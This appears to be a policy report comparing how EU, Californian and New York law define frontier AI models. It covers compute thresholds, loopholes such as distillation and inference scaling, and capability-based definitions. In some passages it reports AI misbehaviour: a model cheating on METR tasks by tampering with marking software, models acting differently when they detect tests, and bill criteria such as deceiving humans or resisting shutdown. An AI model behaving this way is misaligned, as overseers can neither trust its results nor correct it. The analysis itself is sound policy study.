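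Developers in Europe may use any method to estimate training compute if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. That tolerance is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks. SB 53 prescribes no method and sets no margin of error, so a Californian developer that arrives at 9.6 × 10^25 must decide for itself whether that is safely below 10^26.

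### What belongs in the total

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to AGORA's copy of the text. A developer therefore can't stop counting when the original run ends. But the text doesn't mention compute used to prepare training data.

The European Commission starts from the broader principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

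This rule applies only if the data is not publicly accessible. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other online data. But the exclusion also covers data that a developer generates and publishes itself. Producing 10 trillion tokens with a dense 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, or 80% of the EU threshold, and publishing the tokens would remove those operations from the count. Few developers may want to give competitors such valuable data, but a developer only slightly over the threshold could publish just part of it.

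The two texts treat the main items as follows:

| Item | California SB 53 | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | No express rule | Count, including discarded samples |
| Public synthetic data | No express rule | Leave out |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No express rule | Leave out |
| Training separate models that grade answers | No express rule | Leave out |
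| Safety tests and other evaluations | No express rule | Leave out |
| Abandoned runs | No express rule | Leave out exploratory research; no express rule for a main run |
| Merged models | No express rule | Count the compute behind all the combined weights |
| Number formats | Count integer and floating-point operations; no express rule on precision | Count operations equally at any floating-point precision |
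| Another company's earlier training | Unclear | Count it in the model's total; separate test for who has the duties |
| Permitted error | None stated | 30% |

Abandoned work can matter even when a training run succeeds. Suppose training becomes unstable after 6 × 10^25 operations, so the developer returns to a copy saved at 5 × 10^25 and trains for another 4.5 × 10^25. The finished model is the product of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.05 × 10^26. In Europe the discarded part probably doesn't count, because it contributed only lessons for the engineers. In California a developer could make the same argument, but the Attorney General could reply that the discarded part belonged to "the original training run".

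Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters to combine their strengths. Both models often descend from the same base, so the base's compute could be counted twice. If the base took 8 × 10^24 operations and each version took another 10^24, adding the full totals for both models gives 1.8 × 10^25. Counting the base only once gives 10^25, which is not above the EU threshold. The Commission's instruction to include the compute behind the combined weights doesn't settle which total is right. The second seems more sensible, since the base was trained only once.

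Developers have less scope to lower their compute total by changing number formats. The Commission gives operations on short and long numbers equal weight, which the chip export rules do not, so training with shorter numbers doesn't reduce the total. SB 53 refers simply to operations, which suggests the same treatment. It also explicitly covers integer operations, whereas the AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point ones. That difference would matter in Europe if developers learned to train large models mainly with integers.

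The guidelines also cover what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the large initial training run as work on the same model, so a company that adapts one base for coding, medicine and customer service can't present the results as three models. It is less clear whether the company must add the compute for the three adaptations together. If the base took 8 × 10^24 operations and each adaptation took 10^24, each product used 9 × 10^24, counting the base, but the total for all the work is 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission's broad reading of "model" favours the higher figure, though the Commission gives no example of such a case.

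### The lower European threshold

The EU also has lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, for general-purpose AI models, its nearest equivalent to foundation models. The Act's definition doesn't include a compute threshold, so the Commission added an indicative one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. For this test, developers of models without systemic risk count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so they exclude compute used to generate synthetic data.

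The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission says it removed several models from its list of examples because academic groups and other non-commercial developers had built them only for research, and then raised the figure. The eight models on the final list have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The largest took the least compute because its developer trained it on far fewer tokens than some of the smaller ones.

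The 10^23 figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech well. A smaller model can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission treats computer code as text, so a programming model above the figure is presumed to be general-purpose, and its developer would have to argue that its abilities are narrow.

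### Compute that another company spent

Developers often build on models that others have trained. The European Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be the provider of the modified version, with its own duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that used more than 10^25 to modify it would meet this threshold. The modified version would also count as a systemic-risk model because the original was one.

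The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. But a fraction lets modifiers use more compute as the original models grow. A company could add 1.5 × 10^26 operations to a model that took 5 × 10^26 and stay below a third, even though the addition alone exceeds the American frontier threshold. SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount instead, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final bill added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifiers.

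If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission replaces that figure with the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company modifying a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would face a limit 50 times lower than if it knew the figure. This gives modifiers a reason to find out the original figure, but also to favour a high estimate of it.

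A model can also cross the threshold without anyone taking on the heavier duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the original developer stayed below 10^25, and the second company added less than a third of the original compute. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change was significant.

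SB 53 may have a similar gap. If one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25, the result appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer partly by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company used only 3 × 10^25. On that reading, no frontier developer has duties for the model. A court might instead attribute all the compute behind the finished model to the second company, since the law requires developers to count the original run. Stating this explicitly in the law would remove the doubt, but it would also bring in companies that make modest changes to very large models.

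These gaps mattered little in practice when the Commission wrote its rule. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, assumed that no existing modification would make anyone the provider of a systemic-risk model, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that reviewed the draft. The final guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning can now account for a large share of a model's training compute, so companies that build on open models have more reason to approach the limit.

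The Commission has since published further answers on modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions operational control over the resulting system as a consideration alongside the level of modification. The counting rules seem unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

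### What outsiders can estimate

Pistillo and colleagues describe compute as verifiable after training, which is true for someone with access to the developer's records. Outsiders can estimate it nearly as well for some open models. If a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, anyone can apply the first formula, though they may have to guess how much reinforcement learning followed.

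Outside counts are very uncertain. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. More than a third of the combined list was in doubt.

No public compute estimates appear to exist for the leading closed models of 2026. Their developers generally keep parameter and token counts secret, so an outsider has to estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose press reports suggest that a company trained a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the run lasted between 60 and 120 days at 25% to 45% utilisation, it took between 1.3 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations, all of which is above the American threshold. With 30,000 chips, the same assumptions give between 3.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26, and an outsider can't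 tell whether the company is covered.

Regulators do not necessarily know how much compute a developer has used. In Europe, a developer must estimate its training compute before the main training run. If it expects to cross 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and the method used. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total, but need not notify the Commission unless its forecast changes. California does not require even covered developers to state their training compute in their transparency reports, so the state may learn that a company considers itself covered without seeing the calculation.

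## Capability that a count of training compute misses

A dangerous model can fall below a threshold even when its training operations are counted accurately, because developers have several ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sorts these techniques into four groups: fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model (which includes distillation), model expansion, and extra computation when the finished model answers a question. The paper's measurements date from 2018 to 2024, and California and New York have since adopted broader counting rules than those in the texts it examined.

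| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | California, and New York as amended | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None given; adding 15% produces a detectable gain | Counts | Counts |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10 times | No rule on the teacher's training | Leaves out the teacher's training |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Both stages probably count, but not the saving | Same |
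| More computation per answer | About 100 times; 1,000 to 10,000 times for maths and code | Does not count | Does not count |

Training methods also improve every year, which lowers the compute needed for a given ability even if a developer uses none of these techniques.

### Distillation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the fullest form of distillation, a student model trains to match all of a teacher model's probabilities, which carry more information than ordinary text. A developer that can't see those probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

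The evidence for a tenfold saving is uneven. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, the saving was 50-fold. Some of their other figures compare the sizes of the two models, which doesn't establish a saving in training compute because a small model can train for a long time.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on its R1 model described fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each one twice, fine-tuning on R1's examples, a form of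 distillation, took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations and cost roughly $2,000. That is about 0.04% of the 3.5 × 10^24 or so operations used to train the base model. One competition can't show that the fine-tuned model matched R1 in general, but the model gained a great deal from this small amount of extra compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, keeps it private and sells only the student. The American state laws partly deal with this. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and a large developer's framework must cover its internal use of the teacher. But a student below 10^26 operations needs no transparency report, and the developer need not report incidents that involve only the student. A company that distils somebody else's model, and trains nothing above the threshold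 itself, has no frontier duties.

### New York's $5 million clause

The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), tried to close this gap. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, or one made by distilling such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

At the chip speed and $2-an-hour rental price used earlier, $5 million pays for 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a laboratory spent $278 million training a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then $28 million distilling it into a student with 2 × 10^25. The original Act would have covered both models. The laboratory would have needed a published safety protocol before releasing the student, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act covers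 only the teacher because it has no distillation clause.

The clause reached fewer companies than it seemed to, because only a "large developer" had duties, meaning a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A rival that spent $28 million each time it distilled the same teacher through the teacher's public interface would have stayed outside the law until its fourth such model. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* makes the general point that the clause extended the law to more models, while the cost test limited which developers it covered.

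The wording left other ways out:

- Distillation meant a "supervised learning technique", so a developer could argue that reinforcement learning with the teacher as the grader didn't count.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher, which excluded a student of equal size.
- The teacher had to qualify through its own compute and cost. A developer could distil a large model into a medium one, then the medium one into a third, and the third would not be covered.
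- Compute cost included only the "final training run". A developer that trained a student normally for $25 million and distilled into it at the end for $1 million could claim that only the last million counted.

Better drafting could fix all four problems, but the $5 million floor is harder to fix. It exempted students and hobbyists, but it would also have exempted the DeepSeek student model, which cost about $2,000.

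A Michigan bill avoids the need to prove distillation. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill drops the compute threshold and covers a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model. The bill would cover the laboratory in the example however it made the student model, but it would miss cheap distillation for the same reason New York's clause does.

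### Adding the teacher's compute

A law could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Curl (2025) suggests in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that California may need to do this. He assigns the task to the state's Department of Technology, but the department can only recommend changes to the definition, so the Legislature would have to adopt them.

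In the example above, the student's total would become 2.2 × 10^26, which would make it a frontier model. But the same rule would also cover tiny projects. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The run took 26 minutes on 16 chips and would cost about $14 at the prices used here. If the Gemini model took more than 10^26 operations, which Google hasn't disclosed, the fine-tuned Qwen model would be a frontier model too. The rule would therefore need a minimum for the student's own compute, but any minimum high enough to exempt a university team would probably exempt the DeepSeek student as well.

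Legislators would also have to say who is treated as having used the teacher model's compute. If it counted towards the distilled model but not towards the person who distilled it, SB 53 would have the same gap it may have for companies that build on open models, where a model qualifies as a frontier model but nobody qualifies as its frontier developer.

Counting a teacher model's compute toward the total for a model trained on its outputs requires someone to identify the teacher and find out how much compute it used. Curl points out that Alibaba did not disclose the compute behind Qwen, so neither a company building on it nor a regulator can look up the figure. They can estimate it for some open models. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 gives 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for the largest version, which implies about 5 × 10^24 operations. But that estimate covers only Qwen3's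 own training. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 partly on text from other models, their compute would belong in the total as well, and so would that of any models whose text was used to train them. A developer may even train on another model's output without knowing it, since text from chatbots is now all over the web.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler fix, dividing the threshold by ten for any model made by distillation or a similar technique. The threshold for these models would be 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe, and nobody would need to know the teacher's compute. They argued at the end of 2024 that regulators could handle the lower thresholds because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24. However, developers now commonly train on text from other models, so unless the law said how much of it counts as distillation, the lower threshold could apply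 to almost every developer.

### Building on existing models

Earlier texts left a bigger gap for fine-tuning than current ones do. Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 counted it only when the starting model was above the threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, given it another 9 × 10^25 operations of general training, and apparently stayed outside SB 1047. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add the compute from the original training and the fine-tuning together.

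Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the original compute, so that ordinary adaptation doesn't bring a model into scope. They derive the figure from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. In this one, error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% improvement, which takes (1/0.98)^(1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

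This calculation finds the point at which average prediction error detectably improves, but average error is a poor guide to particular skills. Muennighoff and colleagues' $14 run used about 10^19 operations, less than a three-hundred-thousandth of the base model's compute, and raised the model's score on the same mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. The test has only 30 questions, and the fine-tuning probably drew out an ability that the base model already had, but a regulator worried about misuse would still care about the result. SB 53 counts those 10^19 operations, but adding them to the base model's 3.5 × 10^24 barely changes the total.

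Counting all compute from the first operation can also bring in companies that legislators didn't have in mind. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen and has revenue far above $500 million. If it fine-tuned a large enough open model for customer service, it might technically become a large frontier developer. But if the original compute didn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, could build very capable products on open models with little oversight. Curl would count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb, but it would create a new argument over what "substantial" means.

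Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the amended RAISE Act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning a model goes beyond those activities, and the summary doesn't settle whether the Act covers companies that do it.

In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In one experiment, expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute, including the 1% spent on the original small model. At that rate, an ability that normally takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train would take 7.5 × 10^25. California would count all of those operations, and the model would still be below the threshold.

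Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25, for expanded models. They also cite savings of up to 15 times from kickstarting and reincarnation, two techniques that use an earlier model to speed up reinforcement learning. But researchers measured those savings in agents that play video games, and they may not carry over to language models. A law that gave each technique its own threshold would need revising whenever researchers measured a new saving or invented a new technique.

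### More computation per answer

Inference means running a finished model. A model that reasons at length before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, uses more compute for inference, but its training compute stays the same.

A model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 10^11 operations for each token it generates. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 5 × 10^13 operations. A hundred attempts with 50,000 tokens of reasoning each take 5 × 10^17, or 10,000 times as many. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference improves performance about as much as using 100 times more for training, and that most abilities stop improving beyond that point. With that much extra inference, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26.

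Performance on maths and programming keeps improving for longer with extra inference, partly because a computer can often check the answers. In a 2024 experiment by Bradley Brown and colleagues, a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a success if any attempt passed the automatic tests. More recent gains from longer reasoning alone can be smaller. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their model reason for longer, its score rose from 50% to 57%. Among the risks in SB 53, this suggests extra inference helps more with cyberattacks, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, than with biological weapons, where testing an answer is slow and difficult.

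Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers may not want to rely on heavy inference, because it makes every answer more expensive. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will use it to avoid the law in products with millions of users, but the expense is less likely to deter misuse. At the prices used above, the 5 × 10^17 operations cost about 70 cents, and someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

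Current thresholds count none of this. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and the emerging British rules don't address inference. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. That could work for a service whose developer limits reasoning, but the developer of an open model can't know how much compute its users will buy. The original RAISE Act dealt with inference in its duties instead of its definition. It required developers to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether running the model with "increased computational resources" would raise the risk of critical harm. This made developers, who could investigate the risk, responsible for doing so, but only for models that the compute threshold already covered.

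Regulators could also watch inference through the companies that provide it. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. By his own assessment, they work only if the provider cooperates and the user isn't very capable. They also do little about open models that people run on their own machines.

### Gains in efficiency

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year. An ability first reached at 10^26 operations then needs 10^26 / g^t after t years. It becomes reachable at 10^25 when g^t = 10, so

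t = ln 10 / ln g.

If g is 3, this takes 2.1 years. If g is 6, it takes 1.3 years.

Researchers disagree widely about g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60, and at 60 a tenfold fall takes under seven months. The lower figure matches a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. The study's 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which means a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

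The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how accurately models predict text. An estimate based on how little compute later developers need to match an earlier model's test scores also includes gains from distillation and better training data, so a legislator shouldn't add a separate allowance for those gains.

The gains may not be steady either. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and they concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If they are right, applying a constant g to models far below the threshold will exaggerate how soon those models become dangerous.

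The value of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, matters a great deal over longer periods. Barnett expects compute-based controls to fail at the latest when a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip doing 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Ignoring the chip's limited memory, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today could be trained with that many in about nine and a half years if g = 3, and in two and a half if g = 60.

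Efficiency gains are also a reason to lower the threshold, whereas growth in the largest models is a reason to raise it. If legislators want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, they should lower the threshold in line with g, to about 4 × 10^24 after three years at g = 3. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has yet examined, they should raise it, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that one group of researchers recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26.

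### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Techniques applied after training can greatly improve a model while adding little to its measured training compute. She concludes that thresholds, as governments have written them, are shortsighted and likely to fail.

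Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and say it should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. They defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve testing and risk assessment. They argue that compute suits this purpose better than the alternatives because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Pistillo and colleagues, who also favour using compute to select models for scrutiny, add that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

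DeepSeek's R1 supports Hooker's factual claim. It came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on several maths and science tests, yet the V3 model it was built on used only about a third of the training compute set by the EU threshold. But Hooker doesn't show that another measure would work better before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument about what a law can use at that stage.

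Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter works best for models above the threshold. Later testing can clear a harmless model that the filter selects, but a dangerous model that it misses never reaches that testing. The EU AI Act has some protection against both errors, since a developer can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The American state laws have neither safeguard and use compute alone to decide which models they cover, which gives compute a larger role than Heim and Koessler recommend.

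A filter also works only if regulators learn about the training run. Developers may spread training across separate sites, which makes a large run harder to notice. But a law can require owners to register large computing clusters as well as models, and Biden's executive order had a reporting rule of this kind.

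## Definitions based on what a model can do

Compute is only a proxy for dangerous abilities, so a law could instead define the models it covers by the abilities themselves. It could cover any model that has a specified ability or reaches a fixed test score, such as solving half the problems on a particular test. It could compare each model with the most advanced ones. Or it could list criteria and let an official designate models one at a time.

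American drafters tried defining models by fixed abilities before they settled on compute. Biden's 2023 executive order defined its main category as large models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Its threshold of 10^26 training operations was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions. California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, also covered models expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed.

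### The European comparison

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado gives this as an example of a definition that can evolve, since it refers to the best models of the day and needs no amendment when they improve.

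But a dangerous model can fall outside this definition simply because other models have overtaken it. Suppose one of the best models of 2025 could help a novice make a pathogen. A model with the same ability released in 2027 might be far behind the leaders and so lack "high-impact capabilities", although the pathogen would be just as deadly. The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or which abilities to compare, so it's unclear how to classify a model that leads in biology but trails in everything else.

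The presumption above 10^25 operations saves the European Commission from comparing every model. Under Article 52, a developer that wants to rebut it must submit arguments with its notification showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risks.

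A developer may have to notify the Commission before training has finished, so it may have to argue from forecasts of the model's capabilities. The word "exceptionally" also becomes less accurate each year. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of Grok 3's total, is probably well behind the leaders. If most developers just above the threshold can argue this about their models, the Commission will have to grant many exceptions, refuse developers with good arguments, or use its power to change the threshold.

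Designation covers models on the other side of the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
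- its reach, measured by registered business users and end users.

The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there. This user count could bring a model closer to designation months after release, even though the model hasn't changed. The count works poorly for open models because people who download a copy don't have to register with anyone. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

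Designation could cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which was strong despite its low training compute. There appears to be no publicly known designation of a model below the threshold, or any publicly known attempt at rebuttal. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but a model would be left off that list after a successful rebuttal, so outsiders could learn little about which arguments work.

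### One model, several scores

A statute that uses a fixed test score would need to specify how to run and mark the test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours.

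A law covering models with a time horizon above 40 hours would exclude Sol on the strictest scoring and include it on the other two. Neither the strictest nor the most lenient scoring is obviously right. A model that passes a programming task by tampering with the marking software hasn't shown that it can program, but it has shown some skill at getting around security, which should matter to a law about catastrophic risk. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its test couldn't reliably show whether a model exceeded a 40-hour threshold.

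The software around a model can affect its score as much as the marking does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

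A legal threshold of 80% would cover Astra only under the second set-up. The standard software allows fairer comparisons between companies, but someone planning an attack would use whatever software works best. A law meant to limit danger should therefore use the highest score that reasonable effort can produce. This would make the law less predictable for developers, because an outside programmer could publish better software that pushes a model above the threshold without any action by its developer.

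Benchmarks can also become outdated faster than legislatures can act. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the foundation released it in March 2026, six months before Astra's results. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems between those dates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it, so a benchmark chosen at signing could be useless by the time enforcement begins.

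When a test becomes too easy, the most advanced models are still covered because they score above the threshold. Weaker models also start to pass it, until the threshold covers much of the industry. But if every model scores 98%, regulators can't use the test for a comparison like the EU's, because it doesn't show which models are behind.

### When a low score is worth money

Developers normally want high scores, which attract customers and investors, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to seek low ones. A developer could lower a model's score by testing an early version, withholding tools such as a web browser, or allowing only one attempt at each task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

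A model can also score below a legal threshold by chance. Suppose a law covers models that solve at least 50 of 100 questions drawn at random from a large bank. A model that would solve 52% of the whole bank will score below 50 about 31% of the time. If the developer can take the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model's chance of staying outside the law rises to 67%.

Safety training is a more legitimate way to lower a model's score. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will fail a test of what it knows about them, yet a user may be able to remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Under Biden's order, a model's dangerous abilities therefore counted even if the developer had added safeguards to stop people from using them. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

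Legislators can make capability tests harder to game by requiring an independent tester to choose the questions, run them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and use the best available tools. This gives outsiders access to a dangerous version of the model, so the tester needs strong security. It also makes each test slower and more expensive. A regulator can more cheaply compare what a developer tells it with what the developer tells investors. A company would struggle to claim that its model lags behind its rivals while advertising it as the best in the world.

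### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Capability definitions matter most when a law bans a kind of model outright. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026.

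*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill contains two alternative definitions. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

To apply the first definition, someone would have to list the domains and decide whether to compare the system with an average adult or a leading specialist. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree even about how to define and measure artificial general intelligence, a less advanced category that only has to match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody can stage the event in the second definition as a test. Testers could measure skills that might contribute to it, such as hacking or persuasion, and then guess whether those skills together would be enough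 to bring it about.

The sponsors appear to have narrowed the first definition during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range" of domains, or "can easily be modified" to do so. Their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance across "most domains" and doesn't mention modification. Without the modification clause, a developer could skip a final stage of fine-tuning and claim that the unfinished system isn't superintelligent. But the clause makes the definition harder to apply, because a tester has to predict what other people could do to the model and decide what counts as easy.

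The bill also lists warning signs, and accounts differ on the list's legal effect. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as something to watch for. Crowell & Moring treat other items, such as speeding up AI research and resisting shutdown, as part of the definition of superintelligence. Roll Call's account fits best with the sponsors' release. According to the release, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise both processes, with dangerous capabilities being removed from models but any superintelligence being destroyed.

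| Element | Who could measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds humans in most domains | Testers, once a regulator lists the domains and the humans to compare | After training |
| Can destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody directly | Only by inference from other tests |
| Helps design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Specialists who compare people working with and without the model | After training, over weeks or months |
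| Can deceive humans | Any tester | As soon as the model can hold a conversation |
| Can modify its own functions | The developer or operator, which controls the system's access to its own code | After training, and again when that access changes |
| Speeds up AI research | Mainly the developer, from its own records | During internal use |
| Enters secured systems without authorisation | Security testers with simulated networks | After training |
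| Keeps operating when a human tries to shut it down | Testers who stage a shutdown | After training, for each set-up |

The ability to "deceive humans" is the easiest element of the definition to measure but the least useful. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, so a plain reading would cover most models already on sale. A narrower clause could cover only systems that deceive their own operators without being told to, but testers would then have to establish how a system tends to behave, which is much harder than showing what it can do.

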